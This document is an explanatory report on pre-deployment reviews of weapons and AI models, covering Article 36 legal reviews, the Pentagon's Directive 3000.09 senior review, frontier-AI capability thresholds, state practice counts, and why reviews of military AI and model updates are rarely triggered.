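# Why pre-deployment reviews of weapons and AI models are rarely triggered

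## What is a pre-deployment review, and when does it count as triggered?

A pre-deployment review is a check that a rule requires before a weapon or an AI model goes into use. States have had such a treaty rule for weapons since 1977, and AI companies began writing similar rules for themselves in the early 2020s.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each member state to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Lawyers call this an Article 36 review. The Pentagon has a narrower rule, Directive 3000.09, for autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once activated. The directive dates from 2012, and its latest public version appears to be the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Top defence officials must approve certain autonomous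 weapons before formal development and again before fielding, a procedure known as the senior review. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have promised something comparable in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that specify which safeguards and decisions different model capabilities require.

### The parts of a review rule

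Any rule requiring a pre-deployment review must specify what it covers (its scope), what makes a review compulsory (the trigger), who refers a case (the referral), who judges it (the reviewer) and by what standard. It must also specify whether a rejection is binding, who may grant a waiver, and what record remains.

A rule's other conditions matter only if a product falls within its scope. Article 36 has a very wide scope. The standard manual on it, the International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), extends the duty to weapons of every type, to modified weapons and to off-the-shelf purchases that are new only to the buyer. Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and mines, among other things. Its scope also depends on how "weapon system" is defined. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that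 the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, programmes that now look like ordinary software could fall under the directive.

The trigger is the condition that makes a review compulsory. Under Article 36 it is almost the same as the scope, since a state must carry out a review whenever it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The senior review is triggered only if the weapon is autonomous, is about to enter formal development or the field, and is not in a class that the directive exempts, such as certain operator-supervised defences against missile salvos. For an AI model the trigger can be a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards or take a further decision. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes capability thresholds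 that the company defined with OpenAI. A model that reaches one goes to a joint Deployment Safety Board before its first release.

A review counts as triggered when the condition holds, even if nobody has noticed. For the review to happen, somebody has to read the rule, conclude that it applies and refer the case, and that person usually works for the organisation that wants the product. At the Pentagon, the military services submit their own weapons. If a service asks, a working group can advise it on whether a weapon needs senior review. The ICRC likewise puts the duty to refer on the authorities that develop or buy the weapon, though it adds that a state could let the reviewers open a case on their own initiative. Without that power, reviewers see only what those authorities choose to show them.

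The reviewer may be a single official, a committee or a corporate board. Most states with an Article 36 procedure have placed it under the ministry of defence, which is also the ministry that seeks the weapons. The ICRC accepts this but asks that the reviewers be able to work impartially. An Article 36 reviewer applies the law that binds the state and considers the weapon's normal or expected use, not every conceivable misuse. The senior review also covers design and testing. Among other things, the officials must verify that the weapon lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes an earlier US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, and this flexibility makes the standard easier to pass.

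Article 36 requires a state to determine whether a weapon is lawful but doesn't specify what the state must do if it isn't. The ICRC argues that, as a matter of law, the state should then stop developing or buying the weapon. The Pentagon's directive includes a flowchart that ends, for a weapon that fails review, with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system." Reviewers can also approve a weapon with conditions, such as limits on where troops may use it, or withhold approval until engineers have modified it.

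A waiver is a named official's decision to skip, in a particular case, a review that the rule would otherwise require. An exemption, by contrast, is written into the rule and covers a whole class of cases in advance. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but Article 36 contains no waiver clause.

The ICRC recommends that reviewers archive every opinion, but it recognises no duty to publish the findings. States are obliged only to tell one another what their procedures are. The Pentagon's directive calls for a written determination whenever a weapon is exempted from senior review. These records are mostly internal, so outsiders trying to learn how a rule works in practice often have little more to go on than a count, or an official's remark about one.

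### Required, carried out, consequential

Those remarks need careful reading, because whether a rule requires a review, whether officials carry it out and whether it changes the outcome are separate questions. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a defence news site, that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". This statement is only about whether a review was required, so it would arguably have been true even if some programme had received a waiver, which removes the requirement. A 2019 Congressional Research Service report found that "no weapon system is known to have gone through" the process, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023). That finding is about reviews that officials carried out, and only those that outsiders had heard of.

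In 2023, by contrast, Microsoft reported that it and OpenAI had used their joint board's review process on "several frontier models, including GPT-4". A count of these reviews doesn't show whether the board delayed, altered or refused any of the models.

A required review may never happen, and reviewers may examine a product that no rule obliged them to examine. A thorough review can also leave a product unchanged because nothing was wrong with it. A review can influence a product before reviewers make any formal finding. The ICRC wants reviews to begin at the design stage, partly to spare states the cost of developing a weapon that they may not lawfully use. If an engineer drops an unlawful feature after an early comment from a lawyer, the review has changed the weapon, though the file may show only an approval.

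A review is binding if nobody can skip it unnoticed and a negative finding stops or changes the deployment. Both conditions concern how the rule works, so the review's track record is weak evidence for either. For example, a binding review might approve a hundred weapons in a row, and a programme that had run out of money might end around the time of a non-binding review.

### Why a low count is ambiguous

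If a rule has been in force for ten years and the public record contains one review or none, there are at least five possible explanations, some of them innocent.

Perhaps no case qualified for review. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023 that Directive 3000.09 does not cover the science and technology phase, including laboratory work and field experiments. Breaking Defense noted that even the most advanced autonomous weapons programmes were still at that stage. A rule that applies only once formal development begins can go unused for years without anyone having evaded it. Confirming this explanation would require an inventory of new systems, with their functions and stage of development, and someone other than the sponsors to compare it with the trigger.

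Designers may instead have kept their weapons outside the review requirement. A weapon that engages only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, which gives a team in a hurry a reason to keep the operator in that role. If the operator has a real choice, the rule is arguably working as well as it can. The decision looks much worse if the team always planned to add an autonomous mode in a later software update. The paperwork would look the same at first in both cases, because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons. The difference would show in the design history (early requirements, abandoned features, the dates of changes) and in what the weapon can do two updates later. With AI models, a cluster of test results just under a capability threshold would be suspicious.

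Exemptions and waivers are a third possibility. Breaking Defense gave two possible explanations for the 2019 statement, that reviews had been waived or that no programme had met the trigger. Legislators can now trace waivers more easily. Under a law summarised by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the Secretary of Defense must notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any waiver of the directive, giving the rationale, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The Congressional Research Service also lists a yearly report to the same committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, due through 2029. If the Pentagon complies, a year without waiver notices would rule out waivers as the cause of that year's low count. Ruling out exemptions would require the written determinations.

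Exemptions also change. The 2023 revision widened them, so a weapon that needed senior review in 2022 might not have needed it a year later. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it annually after that. Counts from different years may therefore use different triggers, and the number of reviews could fall without any change in behaviour.

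People may also have ignored the rule, and not always in bad faith. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, told Breaking Defense that the 2012 directive did not make clear whom a programme should talk to or how to start a review. A weapon in service that meets the trigger but has no approval, exemption determination or waiver on file would be evidence that the rule was ignored. Finding one requires access to both the weapons and the files, which in practice means an inspector or an auditor.

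The reviews may also have happened in secret. In September 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop, another defence news site, that the department could not comment on the review process for any particular weapon system. That answer is consistent with any number of reviews, including none. Secrecy about individual weapons may well be justified, but it does not explain the lack of a total. Yearly counts of referrals, approvals, refusals and waivers, with no weapon named, would show whether reviews took place and reveal little else.

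### A worked example with invented numbers

Several of these explanations can hold at once. Suppose a country's armed forces bring in 100 new systems. An outsider who could inspect all of them would judge that 40 fall under the review rule, but the sponsors (the teams that want the systems) judge that only 12 do. Of those 12, nine are exempt, an official waives the review for two, and the reviewers examine one.

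| Stage (invented figures) | Systems left | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| All new systems | 100 | – |
| In scope, on the outsider's reading | 40 | 60 |
| In scope, on the sponsors' reading | 12 | 28 |
| Not exempt | 3 | 9 |
| Not waived, and so reviewed | 1 | 2 |

The largest drop, from 100 to 40, is not a concern because even the outsider thinks the rule doesn't apply to those 60 systems. Of the remaining 40, the sponsors' reading of the scope removes 28, while exemptions and waivers together remove 11. The sponsors' reading is also the stage least likely to leave a record. A waiver needs a signature, and at the Pentagon an exemption requires a written determination, but a team that believes a rule doesn't apply to it has little reason to put that in writing.

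The 28 were not necessarily all missed reviews. The sponsors may be right about the scope, in which case none of the 28 needed a review. Even if the outsider is right, exemptions might have covered many of them. If three in four were exempt, as with the sponsors' 12, seven would have needed a review. If none were exempt, all 28 would have needed one. The number of triggered reviews in this imaginary country, including the three that the sponsors acknowledged, is therefore between three and 31.

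The review rate also depends on which systems are counted. The single review is 1 in 100 of all new systems, 1 in 40 of those the outsider would count, 1 in 12 of those the sponsors counted, and 1 in 3 of those left after exemptions. A critic and a defender of the rule could each cite a different fraction and be accurate.

The government reports one review. A neighbouring country would report the same number if 99 of its 100 new systems plainly fell outside the rule and the other went straight to the reviewers.

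## How many states review whether new weapons are lawful?

About twenty states have confirmed, or at least asserted, that they review whether new weapons are lawful, although more than 170 have joined the treaty that requires them to. Part of the gap is probably due to missing information, since a state can review its weapons without telling anyone. But in *International Law and Weapons Review* (2021), the legal scholar Natalia Jevglevskaja thought it reasonable to assume that most states have no review mechanism.

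### What Article 36 requires and what it leaves open

Article 36 covers new means and methods of warfare as well as new weapons. It applies to a state that buys or adopts them as much as to one that studies or develops them, so a country that imports all its arms has the same duty as one that designs them.

The phrase "in some or all circumstances" in Article 36 of Additional Protocol I covers both weapons that are always unlawful and weapons that are unlawful only in some uses. The ICRC gives poison as an example of a weapon that is unlawful however an army uses it. A weapon with a very wide blast may be lawful against an isolated target but unlawful against one in the middle of a town.

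The article came out of the diplomatic conference that negotiated the Protocol between 1974 and 1977. Jevglevskaja (2017), in *Legal Review of New Weapons*, compared it with 13 earlier instruments on weapons and found no similar mechanism. The conference records leave the delegates' motives unclear, but Jevglevskaja identifies Germany and the United Kingdom as the key states behind the article and suggests that German military rules in force since 1961 might be its predecessor.

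Some armed forces were checking weapons well before that. During the First World War, US Army lawyers advised that new armour-piercing ammunition was lawful, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's (2017) answers to a questionnaire on weapon reviews. Pilots still hesitated to use it because they feared what the Germans would do to them if they were captured. The United States and Sweden had formal review rules by 1974. The United Kingdom set up a formal system only in 1998, when it ratified the Protocol.

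Article 36 does not specify a procedure or a reviewer. The ICRC's 2021 factsheet *Legal Review of New Weapons* sets the minimum at a permanent, formal procedure that is mandatory for all arms development or procurement. Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026) reads Article 36 more permissively, as allowing a state to convene an ad hoc committee or assign the review to a single ministry official. Even a battlefield commander could do it, probably with a legal adviser, although Buchan doubts that commanders would have the technical knowledge to judge complex AI. The *Ukraine Symposium* (2023), from the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, treats the review of new weapons as a task for national authorities, which would rule out a battlefield commander.

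This disagreement affects the count of complying states. If a legal adviser's advice to a commander is enough, many more states may be complying than anyone has listed, though an outsider would have difficulty checking. If the ICRC is right that a standing procedure is the minimum, a state without one is in breach even if an official looks at most of its purchases.

### The counts

Around 2005, one count found nine formal, full-time programmes among the 166 states then party to the Protocol. In 2006, the ICRC listed the nine states that had confirmed to it that they had a national mechanism: Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States has never ratified the Protocol, so eight of the nine were parties.

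Ten years later Gilles Giacca, a legal adviser at the ICRC, said 15 to 20 states were known to conduct their own reviews, out of 174 that had ratified Additional Protocol I. The ICRC's *Legal review of new weapons*, a blog post on the 2016 meeting where Giacca spoke, names six of them but gives no full list. One of the six is again the United States, which has not ratified the protocol, so the 15 to 20 are not all among the 174.

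The best-documented figure is "at least twenty States", from Jevglevskaja's 2021 book, because the book lists them and gives the evidence for each. Nine come from the ICRC's list. Jevglevskaja interviewed the reviewing authorities in four more: Austria, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland. Denmark published its regulation in 2018, and Israel presented its approach at an international meeting in 2016. The remaining five (Argentina, Finland, Italy, Mexico and Russia) said during talks on conventional weapons that they respect or comply with Article 36, and the evidence for these five is little more than their own statements. Excluding Israel and the United States, which are not parties, leaves 18 of the 174 parties, or about one in ten.

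More recent publications have not improved on this. Buchan's 2026 article gives "fewer than 20" countries, but that figure comes from The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019), a commentary with no list of countries or counting method. Nobody has counted again since 2021, so the lower figure is not evidence that the total has fallen.

Twenty is a fairly good minimum for the number of states that claim to have a procedure, but a poor estimate of how many review their weapons in practice. The true number could be higher, since parties can ask one another about their procedures but a state that nobody asks has no reason to appear on any list, or lower, since a government may have a regulation and seldom use it. After attending a week of talks on autonomous weapons in 2019, Jevglevskaja remarked that a lay participant might easily have come away thinking that most of the governments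 present reviewed their weapons conscientiously.

Attendance at specialist meetings is also a poor guide to how many states review new weapons. Fourteen states were the main participants in a British forum on weapon reviews in 2015. In 2018 the ICRC invited representatives of 13 countries to a seminar in Australia, but according to The Strategist, only two countries in the Asia-Pacific region, Australia and New Zealand, were on record as conducting reviews. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a meeting in Geneva in March 2025 at which government experts volunteered presentations on their national practice. Such presentations are more useful than attendance lists, though the states that volunteer are presumably those with a review practice to describe.

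Many of the remaining states, Giacca said, rely on information from manufacturers and on reviews by other countries. Whether that satisfies Article 36 depends on how the buyer uses them. The Dutch reviewers never accept a private manufacturer's assurance that a weapon is lawful. They give weight to another government's assessment if that government substantiates it, or if past experience has given them reason to trust it. A small country that critically checks a foreign review against its own treaty obligations has arguably made the determination Article 36 requires, but one that only keeps the manufacturer's sales material on file has not.

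Well over one in ten of the world's weapons must pass through some legal review, since the twenty states include the United States, Russia, France and several other big producers. China is not among the twenty. Jevglevskaja lists China and Brazil among the states that have doubted whether these reviews are useful for autonomous weapons, and India as a sceptic of Article 36 reviews in general.

### Four national procedures

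The main comparative source is the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute compiled from a questionnaire sent to governments. It covers nine countries. Because each country described its own review procedures, the compendium is a good guide to what their rules provided in 2017 but a weaker guide to whether officials followed them.

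None of the nine states calls its present reviews ad hoc. New Zealand comes closest, with a method that it describes as flexible and a process centred on a single official. Switzerland did not review weapons systematically before 2007, when it made reviews a formal requirement.

| | United Kingdom | United States | Sweden | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | A military lawyer follows each project | The service that wants the weapon | The agency that runs the project | No particular office |
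| At what stage | Three procurement milestones | Varies by service | On request, preferably early | As soon as a weapon is under consideration |
| Who decides | Two military lawyers | An authorised attorney | An independent delegation | Director of Defence Legal Services |
| After a negative finding | No published step | Purchase would breach Pentagon policy | Advice to change the weapon or its use | Weapon may not proceed |

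The British reviewers work in a defence think tank outside the navy, army and air force chains of command. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) describes reviews when the ministry commits money to develop a capability, when it commits to buying a particular weapon, and when the finished weapon enters service. Between these points, the lawyer assigned to the project stays in contact with the procurement team and requires all relevant documents, including trial results, as soon as they exist. The procurement team checks the draft advice for technical errors, and a second lawyer signs the final version. In an emergency, the lawyers may give their view orally and write it up afterwards.

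They also write what they call "non-reviews". If the lawyers conclude that a piece of equipment, such as a new radio, falls outside Article 36, they record that decision for the procurement team and the government's files. This partly fixes the problem in the worked example above, where the sponsors judged that a rule didn't apply and left no record, but only for equipment that reaches the lawyers.

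The ministry reviews equipment even when an ally has already reviewed and fielded it, because states have different obligations and interpret the same obligation differently. For example, New Zealand's reviewers must apply the convention that bans cluster munitions, while the Pentagon's 2017 policy treated them as legitimate weapons with distinct advantages. Reviewers in the two countries could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same cluster bomb.

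In the United States, Pentagon policy requires a legal review, separate from the senior review, and each service handles it differently. The Judge Advocate General of the Army, that service's top lawyer, reviews all weapons the Army plans to acquire. The Navy's counterpart does so while officials are deciding on the programme. In the Air Force, the responsible office reviews weapons on request, but those in highly secret programmes go to the service's General Counsel instead. A service that wants a weapon another service has already cleared must still obtain its own review, although the lawyers often share their opinions.

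The U.S. Department of Defense describes lawyers as supporting the acquisition process, not leading it. If an attorney concludes that a weapon is prohibited, that should stop the purchase, because Pentagon policy requires purchases to comply with international law. But if a weapon is lawful only in some circumstances, an attorney acting alone generally cannot impose limits on its use, and can only advise that others write them into training or the rules of engagement.

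Sweden gives its reviewers more independence than the other three do. The government appoints the members of a delegation that has the status of a separate public authority, and an ordinance requires the armed forces, the procurement agency and others to report all weapon projects to it. The reviews also cover the police and the coast guard. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the delegation handled only around two or three reviews a year. Its approvals and non-approvals are not legally binding. After a non-approval, it urges the agency to modify the weapon's design or limit its use, and the agency can appeal to the government. The right to appeal a non-binding decision suggests that a Swedish agency would find a non-approval awkward to ignore.

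Of the four states, New Zealand has the simplest review process and the strictest consequence for failing it. The Director of Defence Legal Services consults relevant experts inside or outside government. If a weapon fails the review, nobody may develop it, acquire it or bring it into service, and the framework provides no appeal. However, the director's authority comes from orders issued by the Chief of Defence Force, and the acquisition team is largely responsible for the testing. The defence force began keeping a record of its reviews only in the decade before the survey, so no one could reconstruct a reliable total for earlier years.

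The effect of a negative review varies just as much among the other five. Belgium's commission gives advice that its Chief of Defence usually follows. In Norway the minister may set the findings aside, though in practice they carry significant weight. The Norwegian committee can also open a case on its own initiative, which few reviewers can do. Germany treats the legal assessment as binding unless someone overrules it. The Dutch reviewers warn the applicant early if a refusal is likely, so that it can withdraw the request or propose a different weapon. As a result, the number of formal refusals understates how often they object to a weapon.

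Switzerland's rule would be the hardest for a sponsor to evade. A final decision to buy a weapon requires confirmation that it complies with international law. As long as the officials who sign the decision insist on seeing that confirmation, a missing review stops the purchase just as a failed one would.

### Does the duty bind states outside the Protocol?

Twenty-two states had not joined the Protocol when Jevglevskaja was writing, including India, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Pakistan, Turkey and the United States. A rule can still bind these states as customary international law if states follow it widely and consistently, and do so because they believe the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*.

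Jevglevskaja argues that neither element is present. The chapter *Weapons Review Obligation under Customary International Law* (2021) finds no "extensive and virtually uniform" practice of reviewing weapons at the earliest stage of acquisition out of a belief that the law requires it. The Lieber Institute cites the weapons lawyer William Boothby and a manual on air and missile warfare as sources for a customary duty narrower than Article 36. Jevglevskaja examines one version of this duty, to review weapons only before fielding them, and rejects it because it also lacks both practice and belief.

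The count of twenty overstates the evidence that review is a customary duty. A party to the Protocol that reviews its weapons presumably does so because the treaty requires it, and *Identifying Customary LOAC in Practice* (2023) points out that whether it also feels bound by custom would need separate proof. That leaves the non-parties, and Buchan knows of only two that review their weapons, Israel and the United States. Israel calls legal review the best instrument for ensuring that a state uses only lawful weapons, but does not call it a customary duty. The United States calls it a best practice and has said explicitly that it does not regard Article 36 as custom.

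Buchan sets out the strongest reply, which is that a treaty's very wide and representative membership can itself be evidence of custom. International courts have sometimes accepted such evidence to get around the Baxter paradox, in which nearly every state has joined a treaty and few remain outside whose conduct could reveal a separate custom. The argument is stronger if the same duty appears in successive treaties, and Buchan finds an earlier review obligation in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small explosive projectiles. Jevglevskaja's historical study, however, found no real forerunner. Buchan also concedes that the argument is weakened because so few parties seem to carry out the duty and the two non-parties that carry it out decline to call it law.

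The ICRC's 2006 guide said that the duty to review new weapons arguably applies to all states, since it follows from the ban on using unlawful weapons. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a state that buys only ordinary rifles could obey the ban for decades without reviewing anything.

The later version of the argument is better. Article 1 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the law of armed conflict, and Buchan regards this obligation as customary law too. Ensuring respect requires a state to take steps, and it is hard to see how a government could ensure that its forces use only lawful weapons without examining them. Buchan concludes that common Article 1 requires a legal review before a new weapon reaches the battlefield. The United States would presumably answer that a state may choose how to ensure respect, and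 that review is only the best way to do so.

Jevglevskaja's argument about custom in the strict sense is the stronger one for now. That would change only if several more non-parties reviewed their weapons and said that the law obliges them to. Common Article 1 is a more promising basis for a universal duty, but the duty would be narrower. Buchan notes that it would test a weapon only against the law of armed conflict, whereas Article 36 covers every international rule that binds the state, and that it would not require a review during study or development. A government outside the Protocol could therefore spend ten years developing a weapon, have a lawyer review it only in the last month, and still meet its obligation.

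## How do new weapons and military AI escape legal review?

Even a conscientious government reviews only what it considers a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Additional Protocol I defines none of these terms, as Boulanin noted in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (2015). A government can therefore leave weapons and software unreviewed without breaking the rules as it reads them.

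### Software that recommends targets

Lawyers broadly agree that a weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, and that attacks are acts of violence. This definition clearly covers a missile, but it is less clear whether it covers a program that sorts surveillance data and produces a list of names.

The best-known cases are systems Israel used in the war with Hamas that began in 2023. Lavender combines data from many sources to mark people as suspected militants, Gospel does much the same for buildings, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Analysts check the suggestions of Lavender and Gospel, and senior intelligence officers make the final decision. Israel is not a party to the Protocol, so Article 36 did not oblige it to review any of these systems, but a party that bought similar software would have to decide whether the duty applied.

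The argument against reviewing targeting software is that it only makes suggestions, as a junior analyst might, and harms nobody until an officer accepts a suggestion and someone else fires. Lawyers also used to treat "means of warfare" as little more than another term for weapons. Buchan notes that the United States still reviews only weapons and weapon systems. A US Army regulation of 1979 limited a weapon system to components with a direct injuring or damaging effect, a definition that excludes targeting software.

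Buchan takes the opposite view, using a now-common definition of a means of warfare as equipment that isn't itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. Buchan argues that Lavender and Gospel meet this definition because they help operators find people and buildings to attack, even though a human makes the final decision. Boulanin would likewise require a review of any surveillance system that collects and processes information for targeting. Software that only maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would not need a review.

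The case for review is stronger for parties to the Protocol. Article 36 lists means and methods alongside weapons, and the extra words would add little if they covered only things that cause injury directly. The Netherlands and Switzerland say that reviewers of a missile system must consider its targeting sensor. The same reasoning seems to cover software that picks the target an hour earlier. But this argument doesn't apply to the United States, which reviews weapons as a matter of policy and can decide what its reviews cover.

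How engineers divide up a system can also affect how much of it gets reviewed. Buchan treats Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, as a single weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from identifying a rocket to intercepting it. If a separate program identified the rocket and a person passed on its output, a state that defines weapons narrowly might review only the interceptor.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons are unlikely to close this gap. A group of governmental experts (the GGE on LAWS) has worked on a draft since 2024 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its *Rolling text* (2025) covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. It does not cover software that leaves the attack to a person, however heavily that person relies on the software.

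Computer code can also escape review, depending on what a state counts as an attack. Some states include cyber operations that disable a network or delete data, so they would have to review the code as a weapon. A state that counts only physical harm would not have to review that code.

### Upgrades and new uses

In theory, Article 36 does not cover weapons that a state acquired before it joined the Protocol. The United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, so the treaty did not require the country to review its older weapons unless it later changed them.

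Lawyers disagree about how large a change must be to require a new review. The British defence ministry's 2016 account of its procedure promised further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. Buchan requires one only if the change is material. By that standard, a drone made lighter to save fuel needs no new review, but software that defends a state's own networks does if it is modified to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks.

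New uses and new legal obligations can require a review without any purchase, so a procedure built around procurement milestones may never start. Buchan classes attacks by swarms of AI-enabled drones as a method of warfare that needs a review, presumably even if lawyers cleared each drone years ago. Surveillance software for the police needs a review once the state sees a military application for it. A state must also review a weapon again if its legal obligations change, for example when it joins a new treaty.

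### Relying on the seller's review

According to the ICRC's guide, which Buchan quotes, a buyer "cannot simply rely on" the manufacturer's view of a weapon's legality or on another state's evaluation. AI gives buyers another reason for caution, because a target-recognition model that the seller trained and tested in a desert may behave unpredictably in a forest. Even if the seller's testing was honest and thorough, the results may not hold for the buyer.

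Sellers may also be unwilling to reveal how a model works. The rolling text encourages states to exchange review practices while bearing in mind "commercial restrictions on proprietary information". In September 2026, Turkey, which exports armed drones, insisted that nothing in the expert group's final report should require states to share source code or training data, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. A buyer can still demand access in the contract, and might get it if it has other suppliers to choose from.

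Sometimes the seller has no legal review to share with the buyer. Article 36 binds states, so a company that develops a weapon for the open market does not have to review it. Buchan reads the article as requiring the company's home state to review the weapon only once the state "studies" it, for instance when considering an export licence. The company could finish the weapon before any government lawyer sees it, and a foreign buyer might mistake the export licence for a legal clearance.

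### Reviewing after the money is spent

Buchan accepts that a review at the study stage can be light, followed by a more intensive one during development and a shorter one before the weapon enters service. This is sensible, but a light first review makes it easy to postpone difficult questions until the state has spent most of the development money.

The Pentagon's law of war manual describes its policy as requiring "the legal review of the acquisition of weapons or weapon systems". That phrase omits study and development, which Article 36 names, though a military service may still consult its lawyers at those stages.

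The timing of a review affects what the lawyers can ask for. During design, they can ask for a different sensor or a smaller warhead. Once the army owns the finished weapon, the lawyers can restrict its use or reject it, but a redesign will be expensive. According to Boulanin, Sweden and the United Kingdom also consider how the law is likely to develop, so that they don't buy a weapon that a treaty may soon ban.

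### Why testing is the weak point

A lawyer reviewing a new bullet can roughly predict from ballistics results how the next bullet will behave, but with AI the lawyer can judge only the behaviour shown in tests. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that tells combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. A reviewer with those results can approve the vehicle only for the first set of conditions. If the engineers had tested it only in good weather, the reviewer would not have known which limits to impose.

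Good results can also be misleading. Developers often cannot explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so a high score may be partly luck. The training data may be incomplete or biased. An enemy can deceive the system, for example by changing a school bus's appearance so that the software classifies it as a military transport.

To be 95% confident that a system mistakes civilians for combatants less than once in 1,000 encounters, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a mistake. That result holds only for conditions like those tested, so covering ten combinations of terrain, weather and light to the same standard would take about 30,000 trials.

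Boulanin's paper followed a 2015 seminar with six governments, including the United States, France and the United Kingdom. It concluded that assessing new weapons requires significant technical and financial resources, which gives states a strong reason to cooperate. Presumably, few of the states without a review procedure could pay for the testing.

Simulations are cheaper than field trials but useful only if they resemble combat. The 2025 rolling text called for "realistic simulations". By the following September, the text no longer included the word "realistic", and Australia asked for its return, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of one of the expert group's meetings. Ukraine called realistic simulations pivotal. The United Kingdom wanted to require simulations only "when necessary", arguing that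 other evidence might establish how a weapon will perform.

In principle, limited testing should count against a weapon. Buchan says technical experts must satisfy the reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewers may have to confine it to defensive use or predictable environments, require direct human control, or reject it. But a reviewer who lacks both test data and technical staff may not realise how limited the testing was.

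### A drone whose model changes every month

Suppose an army's lawyers approve a drone that finds and attacks tanks without further action by an operator. In tests, its recognition model mistook 10 in every 1,000 civilian trucks for tanks, and the lawyers accepted that rate for use far from towns. Engineers then retrain the model every month. The table applies the 2016 British standard and Buchan's standard to the first four updates.

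| Monthly update (invented) | Review after any change in use or capability? | Review after a material change? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Same outputs, slightly lower battery use | Arguably | No |
| 2. More pictures of the same tanks | Yes, if accuracy changes | Probably not |
| 3. First pictures of snow, for a winter campaign | Yes | Probably |
| 4. Pickup trucks with mounted guns become targets | Yes | Yes |

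A new review is due by the fourth update at the latest, because the drone now attacks a new kind of target that closely resembles a civilian vehicle. It is less clear whether the third update requires one. The engineers may have changed little in the software, but the army now expects to use the drone in conditions the lawyers never considered. Australia's approach would avoid some of these decisions about which updates need a new review, because its 2024 guide extends the legal review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including time in service. Buchan thinks Article 36 does not require review to extend that far.

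Gradual change is harder to catch. Suppose each monthly update only adds tank pictures, but leads the model to mistake one more civilian truck per 1,000 for a tank. After ten months, the rate has doubled from 10 to 20 per 1,000. If the lawyers regard a rise of five as material, they will never hold a new review by comparing each version with the previous month's, whereas a review will be due at the fifth update if they compare it with the version they approved. The second comparison is clearly the right one, but the rolling text doesn't specify a baseline.

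The army also has to notice a rise in the error rate. Reliably telling a rate of 10 per 1,000 from one of 15 takes several thousand test images, and the average could stay the same even if the model has improved in open country and become worse near villages. The army therefore has to test every update properly to find out whether it needs a legal review. The lawyers could reduce this work by writing limits into the original approval, such as a fixed list of targets and a maximum error rate, and asking to see any update that falls outside them.

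The December 2025 rolling text recommends reviewing modifications that have a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. In September 2026 the United Kingdom proposed "material impact" instead, because weapons lawyers know that standard better. Mozambique also preferred "material". Some delegations wanted to merge this clause with the one on new weapons or drop it, but Ukraine objected that it was an important separate safeguard.

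Another clause in the rolling text would limit a weapon's ability to significantly change its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning. It would not cover the drone in this example, because engineers retrain it.

### Is legal review an alternative to a treaty?

Some governments think that national reviews, perhaps improved ones, can deal with autonomous weapons without a new treaty. One state told an earlier CCW meeting that Article 36 was "developed exactly for situations like the one we are now facing". Russia's delegate argued more broadly in September 2026 that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory talks. The delegate saw no convincing case for further restrictions and said each state should choose its own methods of human control.

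Relying on reviews has several advantages. A weapon that cannot be used in line with the law of armed conflict is already unlawful, so a competent reviewer could reject it now. Reviewers can also set conditions for a particular weapon, while treaty negotiators have to write one rule for very different systems. Article 36 already binds Russia, which might never join a new treaty.

In a 2016 briefing paper, the British campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty article, objected that only the states interested in autonomous weapons would review them, in secret and with no formal way for others to comment. Supporters of review reply that governments can exchange practices, and the United Kingdom told the 2026 talks that this would build international confidence. This reply is only partly convincing, because governments have mostly offered to share their procedures, not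 their findings.

The group also expected inconsistent results, since some states consider human rights law in their reviews and others do not. A treaty would give governments less room to differ, but some inconsistency would remain because each would still interpret the text for itself. The group also pointed to a lack of evidence that reviews had kept problematic weapons out of service. Such evidence would be hard to find even if reviews worked, because states keep most of them secret and, when a design changes early, there is no refusal to count.

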